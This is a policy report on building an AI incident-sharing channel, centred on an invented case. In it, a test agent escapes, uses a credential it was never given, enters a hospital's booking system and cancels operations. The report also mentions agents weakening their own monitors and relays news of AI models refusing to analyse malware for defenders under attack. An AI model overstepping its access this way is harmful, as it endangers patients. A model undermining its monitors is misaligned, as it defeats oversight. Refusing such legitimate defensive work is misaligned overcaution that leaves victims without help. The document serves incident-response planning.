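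National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends severity scoring. CoSAI suggests that organisations consider how far the damage could spread, the effect on patients or customers, and their exposure to regulators. The first two matter to everyone responding to the incident, but a developer's exposure to regulators should not affect how quickly a hospital acts.

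Members could agree on one scale, but agencies and hospitals already have their own, often written into other procedures. It is probably easier to send the facts that any scale would need: the harm so far, the worst plausible harm, when it would happen, and how sure the sender is. Each recipient can then use those facts to rate the incident on its own scale. In the hospital case, the engineer would report that they know of no harm so far, but that patients could miss treatment from 08:00.

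### What the message should contain

Existing records of AI incidents are a poor model for such messages. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared them with aviation and cybersecurity records and found that they contain too little about the characteristics of the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts, according to the summary of her talk in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Turri points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) that aviation reports cover the whole timeline from loading to disembarkation, and that cybersecurity has standard vocabularies and a unique identifier for each publicly known flaw.

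A channel could adopt incident identifiers immediately by having its host assign each incident a number. On 11 September 2001, someone escaping from the South Tower stopped to report an injured person on the 44th floor. Operators put the caller on hold twice, and the caller had to tell the story three times. With a shared number and a written record, the second person to answer can read what the caller told the first.

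Turri also suggests linking incident reports to registers of AI systems, which list a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and responsible parties. A developer could keep such a register privately for its agents. Saul recommends cataloguing the roles, keys, service accounts and tokens that an AI system uses before an incident happens. The engineer could then see within seconds that nobody had given the agent the credential in the log.

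Investigators often can't repeat an AI incident to see how it happened, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure to the workshop as short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, argued that investigations fail unless the organisation has already captured what it needs to reproduce the event. That would include the exact model version, its settings and instructions, and what its tools returned. The October guidance adds the model's weights and the test environment, to the extent that investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

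A cloud provider, reseller or other supplier may hold much of this evidence, so workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to notify and commitments to keep evidence. MeriTalk reports that participants also saw that preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them. The hospital agent's transcript, for example, may contain patients' names. The developer can preserve the whole transcript but send the hospital only the appointment numbers and command times, which are enough to start checking.

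Every factual statement should also name its source. A contributor from Mitiga notes in TechRadar that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises treating what an agent says about itself as a claim rather than evidence. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that it "only viewed" the records, the engineer should pass that on as the agent's statement, and the hospital should check its own log.

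### Formats that software can read

Two standards already let organisations exchange cyber threat data automatically. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) sets out how to describe threats in a form software can read. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) sets out how to send and request those descriptions over the internet. OASIS, an international standards body, maintains both.

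A STIX description consists of objects, such as an indicator, a piece of malware or a threat actor, and the relationships between them. Suppose the cloud provider finds the internet address the agent connected from. Its staff create an indicator containing the address and when it was active, and place it in a collection on a TAXII server. Security software at other companies collects new items every few minutes and searches those companies' logs for the address. If the credential opens two hundred customers' systems, all of those customers can start checking without anybody retyping the details.

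Common standards also save work as the group grows. CISA points out that if organisations build a custom link between each pair of systems, the number of links rises steeply. Eight members would need 28 links (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and twenty would need 190. With a shared standard, each member connects its system once.

But the designers of STIX had human attackers and their tools in mind. The current version, 2.1, has an incident object, but according to the specification it is a stub, with little more than a name and a description. The table shows how STIX would handle five kinds of information from the hospital case.

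| Information | Why responders need it | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Others can check whether they run the same model | The software object can hold both |
| The agent's permissions | They show which other systems it could have reached | No dedicated field |
| Tool calls | The hospital can compare each command with its own log | Partial: objects for network traffic and processes, but none for a call and its reply |
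| Reasoning records | They may show what the agent was trying to do, and whether anything instructed it | Free-text note only |
| Status of similar agents | They show whether the incident could continue elsewhere | No dedicated field |

STIX allows users to define extensions, and software that doesn't support an extension can still read the rest of the message. Members of a channel could therefore add the missing fields themselves. An official version is unlikely soon. Workshop participants asked for common formats, and NIST plans to examine whether its guide to sharing threat information, SP 800-150, should cover evidence from AI systems, but MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines. An earlier NIST report from March 2026 found fragmented logs and few ways of sharing incident information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

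Existing AI-specific formats serve other purposes. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework. Its 29 criteria include the severity and type of harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. The framework should help governments compare incidents across countries. It would be less useful to the hospital at night, because knowing the economic sector does not help anyone decide whether to cancel a credential.

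CoSAI's framework covers CACAO, an OASIS format for writing response playbooks that software can read. Members could use CACAO to exchange their if-then plans and automatically check them for conflicting steps. CoSAI's six sample playbooks deal with attackers who poison training data, inject prompts, tamper with an agent's memory or documents, or steal cloud credentials. None addresses an agent that breaks into another organisation's system on its own initiative.

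Members could start with a one-page form that people can read aloud over the phone, with a matching software field for each entry. The form would still work by phone if the network failed.

### Received, accepted, done

During the attack on the World Trade Center, an order to unlock doors throughout the complex, including those to the roofs, went to a security command centre in the North Tower. Damage to the software prevented anyone from carrying it out. The sender of a request therefore needs to know more than whether it arrived. A channel could require three separate replies:

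1. **Received.** A named person has read the message. An automatic reply does not count, since an inbox could have sent one to OpenAI 35 hours before anyone at Services Australia read the email.
2. **Accepted or refused.** The recipient repeats the request in its own words and gives a time for completing it, or explains why it won't do it.
3. **Done.** The recipient reports the result and how it checked.

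Repeating a request back to its sender catches misunderstandings, which is why pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. If the cloud provider answers "We will cancel the credential now", the engineer can correct the provider before the hospital's staff lose access. Each reply needs a time limit, and if none arrives in time, the sender calls the deputy and then the host.

### A first message for the hospital

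In its workshop slides, the Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The warning applies to formal reports, but an organisation can send a first message before the analysis is done if it clearly marks what it knows and what it only suspects.

In the example below, the hospital group and the cloud provider have both joined the channel. All names, times and numbers are invented. The engineer phones both duty officers first and sends the message while they are on the line.

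**Incident 0417, message 1. Wednesday, 02:24 (UTC−5).**

**From:** the developer's duty engineer (deputy: the evaluation manager). To check that this message is genuine, please call back on either of their numbers in the members' directory.

**To:** duty officers at the hospital group and the cloud provider. Copy to the host.

**Sharing:** TLP:AMBER, only for people who need it to act.

This is urgent because an AI agent has been in the hospital group's booking system and may have changed today's appointments, and clinics open at 08:00.

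**Next update:** 02:54, even if we have nothing new.

| | Content | Source or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | An agent in one of our tests logged in to the booking system at 01:52. | Our log |
| Fact 2 | It used a cloud credential with an ID ending in 7Q4F. This is not one of the credentials we gave it. | Our log and agent register |
| Fact 3 | It opened 212 appointment records and sent 31 commands that could change appointments. We cannot see the results. | Our log |
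| Fact 4 | We stopped this agent at 02:16. The credential still works, so the agent is not cut off or contained. | Duty engineer |
| Fact 5 | Forty agents using the same model, version 3.2, were in the same test. We paused them all at 02:19 but have not finished checking their logs. | Duty engineer |
| Inference 1 | Some of today's appointments are probably wrong or missing. | Likely |
| Inference 2 | Nobody instructed the agent to enter the system. | Uncertain; we have not checked everything it read |
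| Unknown | How the agent got the credential, whether it copied records, and whether other agents used the same credential. | |
| Request to hospital group | Save the booking system's audit log from 01:00 onwards. Do not wipe or restore the system yet. Print today's appointments and check them against the log. | Reply by 02:34 |
| Request to cloud provider | Block connections from our test network now. Cancel the credential at 03:15, or earlier if the hospital group has finished printing. Check whether anyone has used it with other customers since 01:52. | Reply by 02:34 |

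The message gives the time zone because the parties may be on different continents. Reports of the Medicare breach differed by a day for that reason. The message identifies the credential by the last characters of its ID, so nobody could use a leaked copy of the message to log in. It leaves out how the agent escaped from the test, because neither recipient needs to know that to protect the patients.

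### What the first update adds

By 02:54 both recipients have replied and the developer has checked more logs. The update refers to the original entries by number and does not repeat facts that are still correct.

| Entry | Update at 02:54 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | A second agent logged in with the same credential at 01:31. We had already paused it. | Corrected |
| Fact 3 | Nine of the 31 commands worked. They cancelled nine appointments, including two operations this morning. | Added from the hospital group's log |
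| Inference 1 | Today's list was wrong. Staff are re-entering the nine appointments by hand. | Now a fact |
| Inference 2 | Still checking. | Unchanged |
| Request to hospital group | Log saved at 02:38. Printing should finish at 03:11. | Accepted, partly done |
| Request to cloud provider | Connections blocked at 02:33. Someone also used the credential in one other customer's system. | Partly done |
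| New request to cloud provider | Search again from 01:31 instead of 01:52. Give the host the other customer's contact details. | Reply by 03:04 |

Either the altered records or the second victim would be enough to move the channel to a joint response. The corrected login time matters just as much, because the provider had searched only from 01:52 and could have missed other systems that the second agent entered in the previous 21 minutes. If the developer had replaced the old time in a new version of the message without pointing out the change, the provider's staff might not have noticed that they needed to search again.

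## What keeps the channel working when reports flood in?

The 02:24 message goes to two duty officers who have time to read it. If the same credential opened two hundred customers' systems, the host might get two hundred replies in an hour, many with the same questions. Members would then need surge capacity, which has four parts.

| Part | What runs short | What members can arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
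| Network capacity | Phone lines, and the servers that receive reports | Priority calling and a second way to send reports |
| People who assess reports | Analysts who can work out what a report means and who has to act | An on-call list, and training for staff borrowed from other work |
| Specialist help | Experts in a particular cloud service or hospital system | Agreements to lend staff |
| Computing power and AI models | Machines and models for searching logs and analysing malicious code | Approved accounts with high enough usage limits |

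### The software flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 a wave of software flaws showed how suddenly demand can rise. The most serious were in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The same day, the NSA told organisations to take their websites offline if they could not install the fixes immediately, according to AFP's *US spy agency urges worldwide website updates after cybersecurity flaws exposed* (2026).

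Public bodies in at least nine countries took websites or services offline. The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) lists cases in Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, the Czech Republic and Japan. The British government did the same, according to The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026), and so did the Canadian government. Many Dutch hospitals closed their websites. Most of these bodies acted as a precaution and had seen no attack.

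The people who found the flaws had tried to prevent a rush. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known of an underlying weakness since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif found an exploit using an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own researchers found one the same day. The developers spent two months on the repair, while OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, the Super Intelligence Force and foreign agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. They planned to publish on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and they had to release the fixes a day early.

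Attackers moved quickly. Global News' *Statistics Canada website down as internet hit by millions of hack attempts* quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who counted thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Few seem to have succeeded. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports far fewer confirmed break-ins than attempts, and explains that an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. One campaign did take over 24 firewalls in the United States and East Asia.

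Security teams were already busy. Microsoft had released 1,411 fixes on 13 October, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). It also cites a survey in which 22% of British security chiefs admitted calling in sick or booking holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly release. Serious flaws in GitLab and other widely used software became public in the same week as those in PHP. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in known flaws does not prove a similar rise in successful attacks, but somebody still has to assess each flaw.

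None of this was a control incident, but a widespread AI incident could also leave hundreds of organisations needing the same answer on the same night. The NSA's public post gave the organisations affected in October a shared answer, which must have saved many phone calls. The host of an AI channel could likewise publish a short instruction early, while its staff were still assessing individual reports. It would also need a second way to receive reports, because a web form running on PHP might have had to go offline on 21 October with everything else.

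### How a queue builds up

Suppose the host has four analysts on duty and each report takes one of them 1.5 hours. Together they can handle about 2.67 reports an hour (4 ÷ 1.5). Two reports normally arrive each hour, so the analysts keep up. Then a widespread incident raises the rate to 10 an hour for six hours.

The queue grows by 7.33 reports an hour, leaving 44 waiting when the six-hour surge ends. Arrivals then fall back to two an hour, so the analysts can shrink the queue by only 0.67 reports an hour. They need 66 hours (44 ÷ 0.67), almost three days, to catch up. If they work in order of arrival, a report that comes in at the end of the surge waits 16.5 hours before anyone starts on it.

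Sixteen analysts would have kept pace, since they can handle 10.67 reports an hour. But keeping sixteen on duty every night for a rare event would be wasteful, and there are cheaper ways to shorten the delay.

| Arrangement | Waiting after six hours | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts | 44 reports | 66 hours |
| Five analysts | 40 reports | 30 hours |
| Four analysts, with twelve more from the third hour until the queue is clear | 20 reports | 2.3 hours |
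| Four analysts who merge duplicates | Work equal to about 10 reports | 15.6 hours |
| Sixteen analysts | None | None |

Adding a fifth analyst barely shortens the queue but more than halves the time to clear it, because the team's spare capacity on a normal day doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 reports an hour. An on-call group removes nearly all of the delay after the surge, even if it arrives three hours late.

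The row on duplicates assumes that six of every ten reports during the surge describe something the analysts already know about, and that an analyst can recognise each of these in six minutes. An hour's reports then need 6.6 hours of work instead of 15 (four new reports at 1.5 hours each, plus six duplicates at 0.1). Four analysts fall behind by 2.6 hours of work every hour, or 15.6 over the whole surge. After the surge, they have one spare hour between them every hour, so they catch up in 15.6 hours. Seven analysts could keep pace throughout.

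Duplicate reports are common when many people examine the same thing, as Calif and OpenAI found on 11 August. Analysts should merge duplicates but keep every report. If two hospitals report the same stolen credential, both need a call, and each may have evidence that the other lacks. The host could put both reports under one incident number and keep a separate list of victims.

The order of work matters too. If ten reports arrive in an hour, one analyst could spend that hour giving each a six-minute first check as it comes in, while the other three do the full assessments. If one report in ten is urgent, it could go to whichever analyst finishes next, usually within half an hour. The total work would stay the same, but a hospital with clinics opening at 08:00 would not have to wait behind a company asking for general advice.

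The model treats reports as arriving evenly, but real ones come in bursts. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 45 minutes even on a normal day. The model also assumes that borrowed analysts work as fast as experienced ones, that nobody tires, and that people who get no answer don't resend their reports. The real delay would be longer wherever these assumptions fail. But analysts may get faster once they have seen the same problem several times, and software could do some of the sorting.

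### Getting a call through

An incident that damaged telephone networks, or led millions of people to use their phones at once, could prevent the duty officers from reaching one another. The United States has three services for such emergencies, which CISA manages and describes in its *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

| Service | What it does | What users must arrange | Main limits |
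|---|---|---|---|
| Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) | Gives calls priority on congested landline networks | A card with an access number and a PIN; free | Needs a dial tone; calls get priority only inside the US |
| Wireless Priority Service (WPS) | Gives calls priority on mobile networks | Activation on each phone; no extra charge | Does not interrupt calls in progress; does not work on prepaid phones |
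| Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) | Makes telecoms companies repair or install enrolled lines first | A code for each line, which can take up to 30 days; companies generally charge fees | Nobody can request priority repair after a line has failed |

GETS can hold a call in a queue for up to 30 seconds until a line is free, and can send it through another long-distance company if the usual one is unavailable. Its designers aimed for 90% of calls to get through when traffic is eight times the network's normal capacity, and CISA reports that the service has met or beaten this target in real emergencies. CISA gives a success rate of 95% for WPS, which users reach by dialling *272 before the number.

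Health care and information technology are on CISA's list of eligible sectors, so the hospital group, the cloud provider and probably the developer could all enrol. They should enrol their night engineers as well as their executives. CISA advises users to practise with GETS in exercises so they remember how it works.

The services solve only part of the problem. OpenAI could not have used them to get priority on an Australian network. A GETS call looks like any other to the person who answers, so it would not help the hospital's duty officer decide whether the engineer was genuine. If all four analysts are busy, a call that gets through still has to wait. Members also need backup systems in case an intruder compromises the channel, which is a separate problem from congestion.

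### Borrowing experts from other companies

American electricity companies lend one another repair crews after storms. In 2016 the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), through which the industry works with the federal government, began applying this idea to cyberattacks. Its Cyber Mutual Assistance programme has more than 190 members, who serve over 85% of US electricity and gas customers, according to an ESCC brochure.

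Companies join when there is no emergency. Each signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator who has technical skill and the authority to act for the company. ESCC's *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program* describes the help as advisory and short-term. The help can include people, services or equipment, and no member has to provide it. The American Public Power Association adds that members can meet twice a year for training and exercises, so some will already know one another when they call for help.

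ESCC's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016) covers all the information members share under it, even what a visiting expert sees on a screen. A member may use the information internally to protect itself against a cyber emergency, but generally needs permission to share it with anyone else. If a court or agency demands the information, the member must tell the other members within five business days and can comply without breaching the agreement once seven more have passed. A member can leave with ten days' notice, but its main duties last another ten years.

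An AI channel would have to settle the same matters with a more varied group of members.

| Matter | How the electricity programme settles it | What an AI channel could add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A named coordinator; help is voluntary | A list of experts by skill, with the number of hours each employer would normally release them for |
| Costs | The company that gets help reimburses the helper | A shared fund that pays first and recovers the money from whoever turns out to be responsible |
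| Liability | The confidentiality agreement does not promise that shared information is accurate, and has no terms on damage caused by the help itself | A rule on who pays if an expert's advice damages a system |
| Confidentiality | One agreement that everyone signs beforehand | Advance permission to warn likely victims who are not members |

The electricity programme's rule on costs is reasonable between companies that may each need help one day. It would be harsh on a hospital whose only involvement was owning a system that somebody else's agent entered. But investigators may not know for weeks who was responsible, and experts should not have to wait for that answer, so a shared fund makes sense.

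The gap on liability is more awkward. Suppose an expert from another developer advises the hospital to restore its booking system from a backup, which erases the day's appointments. The hospital might sue, and developers that foresee such lawsuits might refuse to send anyone. Because help in the electricity programme is advisory, the company receiving it presumably still decides what to change. Members of an AI channel could put the same rule in writing and make helpers liable only for serious negligence, but their lawyers and insurers would need to agree to this before an emergency.

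Mutual assistance also has a limit that no contract can fix, which is that members may all need help at once. A storm usually hits one region, so crews from elsewhere can help, but the PHP flaws affected organisations across the world on the same day. An escaped AI agent that exploited a common cloud service could do the same. Members should therefore also have arrangements with outsiders, such as security companies, universities and recently retired staff.

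An AI channel could have outside experts check reports before they reach a busy hospital or developer. A project called Patch the Planet uses this method for software bugs, though as planned work rather than in an emergency. OpenAI paired engineers from the security company Trail of Bits with the volunteers and small teams who maintain widely used open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, who worked with AI models and found hundreds of bugs in the first week. They submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. That many findings could easily have overwhelmed the maintainers, so engineers check them first, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

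### When AI models refuse to help defenders

Security teams increasingly use AI models to read logs and malicious code, but a model's safety filters may not distinguish a defender from an attacker. In mid-October 2026 an intruder broke into a system at OpenCode, which makes a programming tool, and obtained access keys that some customers had stored there. One customer said the resulting AI charges came to $1,700. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that OpenCode's team faced 48 hours of continuous attacks, and that the AI models it was using refused to process the malicious code.

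The team solved the problem when it gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives approved defenders less restricted models. Hugging Face had met similar refusals in July, and its staff turned to a Chinese model with public weights, according to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which relays a report by Axios.

In an opinion article in Mint, two Yale law students, Dagher and Xiao, propose an emergency line for such cases. A victim would call the government, CISA would help verify the caller's identity, and the victim would then get monitored access, perhaps for 72 hours, to models without the usual filters. They say that OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack and happened to be accepted during it. A victim that had never applied might have waited much longer.

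The article exaggerates two points compared with the news coverage. It credits OpenAI's model with discovering the PHP flaws, but DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* credits Calif's researchers, who used the model, and notes that the company Wiz found the flaws independently. The article also claims that the flaws let a stranger take over any website, but Hacktron's account shows that an attacker had to adapt the exploit to each site. Neither exaggeration weakens the case for the emergency line, because the news reports confirm that models refused to help OpenCode and Hugging Face.

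Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) is cited as a precedent, but it supports a different design. Under TSP, an organisation can urgently request a new line, but it gets priority repair only if it enrolled before the failure. An AI version would verify likely victims beforehand and give them dormant accounts to activate during an attack.

#### The risk of helping an attacker

A model that can explain malicious code can often write it too. A criminal could set up a company, attack it and ask for help as its owner, or pose as a real victim whose email they controlled. AI companies say they must limit access to their strongest models for this reason, according to SBS.

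Dagher and Xiao reply that attackers already download models and remove the safeguards, so the filters mostly hinder defenders. Hacktron's tests suggest that the best restricted models still gave attackers an advantage in October. Those models adapted the PHP exploit to a new target within hours, while the downloadable models tested failed to do so. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, which would weaken the case for strict limits, but for now an impostor could do a lot of damage in 72 hours.

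Developers have disagreed about how much to restrict access to their models. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered special versions of its models to vetted agencies at every level of government, while Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small consortium. The table below covers the safeguards that Dagher and Xiao propose and two that OpenAI already uses with security companies, as described in Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026).

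| Safeguard | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check by CISA | Quick for the nearly 7,800 infrastructure organisations that, the article says, use CISA's free scanning service | Slow for others; may not catch someone using a stolen account |
| 72-hour limit | Would have covered the 48-hour attack on OpenCode | Long enough to build an exploit |
| Monitoring | The developer can cut off a user who starts attacking others | Somebody has to watch, even during a surge |
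| Penalties for lying to a federal agency | Deter people within reach of US courts | Do little to deter hackers abroad |
| Agreed scope | Limits the work to the victim's own systems | A model may be unable to tell whose system it is examining |
| Access held by an approved security company | The victim gets the findings but never the model | These companies could also run out of staff |

The last arrangement seems the best starting point for small victims. At a June panel, Comcast's Vaibhav Garg said that many organisations cannot run the models, check the findings and repair the problems at scale (Broadband Breakfast, *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*, 2026). A hospital with two computer technicians would get little from a powerful model in the middle of the night, but it could send its logs to a security company that already had access to one.

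A victim also may not need the least restricted model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red adds models trained to find flaws and build exploits. In OpenAI's tests of requests from security researchers, the ordinary model complied with 1.5%, the same model under Blue with 2%, and the specialised model under Red with 95%. Blue is still very restrictive for some kinds of research, but it was enough for OpenCode to resume its investigation. An emergency line could offer Blue first and require a second approval for anything more.

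Larger organisations can arrange their own AI capacity in advance. The training organisation SANS warns that setting up computing capacity takes weeks, citing lessons from a July incident that matches the Hugging Face break-in. It recommends that most organisations rent AI capacity under a pre-approved agreement instead of buying hardware, and use software that can switch between models. It also advises testing a downloadable model for hidden behaviour before relying on it, which the affected team admitted it had not done.

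A channel should offer models from at least two suppliers, so that victims never depend on the developer whose agent is under investigation. If Hugging Face had relied entirely on OpenAI's models in July, it would have been investigating OpenAI's agents with a tool that OpenAI could restrict or withdraw.

### Can public agencies supply the extra capacity?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and set up a dedicated AI emergency unit. The federal body with the most relevant expertise is now CAISSI, the NIST centre that asks developers for voluntary incident reports. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

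Keeping one desk in the queue example staffed at all hours takes about five people, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness. Four desks would need 20 analysts. If each analyst cost $200,000 a year, the team would cost $4 million, or 40% of the centre's budget, before any spending on model testing. Sixteen desks would need 80 people and cost $16 million. The $200,000 figure is an assumption, but even at half that, the larger team would take 80% of the budget.

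CISA would handle much of the work with victims, and CAISI is not meant to be an emergency service. But CISA's analysts would need someone to explain what an AI agent's records mean, and CAISI may struggle to lend them staff. The Associated Press reports that staff have left, that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs CAISI too. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that closer ties to the White House will bring more money.

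Companies can offer far more. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised model access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). That is 100 times CAISSI's annual budget, although much of it is access to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI gains customers if defenders come to depend on them.

The government could hire security companies by the hour and borrow analysts from other agencies, which would cost much less than employing 80 people permanently. It would still need a few experienced staff of its own to train the borrowed analysts, check the contractors' work and decide which victims to help first. Losing them would harm CAISSI most, because a new recruit cannot learn the job during an emergency.

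## Who may join, who sees what, and how are intruders kept out?

During a surge, borrowed analysts and outside security companies would need access to the channel alongside its regular members. Any of them could leak a patient's name or let in an impostor, so the host, the organisation that runs the channel and administers its rules, has to decide who joins and what each person sees.

### Government, industry or an independent body

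The channel's host could be a government agency (as CISA is for the JCDC), an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, or an independent organisation such as a university institute.

| | Government agency | Industry body | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Victims know whom they are calling; developers may fear penalties | Strong among members; victims may doubt its loyalties | Starts low, because few people know it |
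| Speed | Quick access to police and other agencies, but officials may need approval to send warnings | Quick between developers, but with no ready route to victims | Depends on its night staff and its government contacts |
| Legal protection | Strongest where a statute covers the reports | Contracts, which bind members but not courts or regulators | Contracts, unless a statute names the body |
| Accountability | To legislators, courts and auditors | To the companies that fund it | To its board, and to any auditors its charter requires |
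| Conflicts of interest | It may regulate, prosecute or buy from the developer | Its members compete, and one may have caused the incident | Its funders may expect favours |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. A government host increases the fear of penalties, while an industry host increases the fear of helping competitors. An independent host could ease both fears, but independence is a matter of degree. For example, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades without regulating or competing with the companies concerned, but its main sponsor is the Pentagon.

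### A design from 2024

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) worked out a host's role in detail in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Their scheme covers dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that could seriously threaten security or public health. They adapted it from the way researchers privately report software flaws so that companies can fix them before criminals learn of them.

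1. A **finder** reports evidence of the capability to the developer and to a coordinator. Finders can be developers, contracted testers, government evaluators or independent researchers.
2. The **coordinator** sorts the reports and passes the important ones to the agency that leads on that kind of risk.
3. That agency works with other **defenders**, such as AI companies, cloud providers and, for biological risks, companies that make DNA to order.

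In their invented example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, that country's attacks achieve little.

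The hospital group has only until 08:00, so the engineer should call the hospital directly and copy in the host, rather than lose time waiting for a coordinator to sort the report. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this, since they intend the coordinator to supplement direct contacts and expect the developer to lead the first response to a loss of control.

They also found in 2024 that no US agency was clearly responsible for AI-specific risks such as deception and autonomy. Now NIST, the NSA and a White House task force all have some role in addressing these risks, so a coordinator might struggle to choose between them.

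O'Brien and colleagues would ideally put the coordinator inside the US government but accept that an outside body could do the job. A dispute that began the following year gives developers a reason to prefer an outside body.

### Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic?

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked the company in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

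On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or invoke a law that would compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

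Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Pentagon's reasons, which came largely from a memo by its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model's safeguards, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He thought this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

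In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the broader case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said it could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon was already running, and the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could.

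Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on risks from "an adversary" | A 2018 procurement law, on risks from "any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No; nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes; its training limits what Claude will do, and its motives don't matter |
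| Was this retaliation for its opinions? | Yes | No; the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
| Should the Pentagon have heard Anthropic first? | Yes | Any error was harmless, since the Pentagon heard it later |
| Present effect | An injunction blocks the wider ban | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling rather than rejecting it, so both stand. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

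On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

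### Could a developer in such a dispute rely on a government channel?

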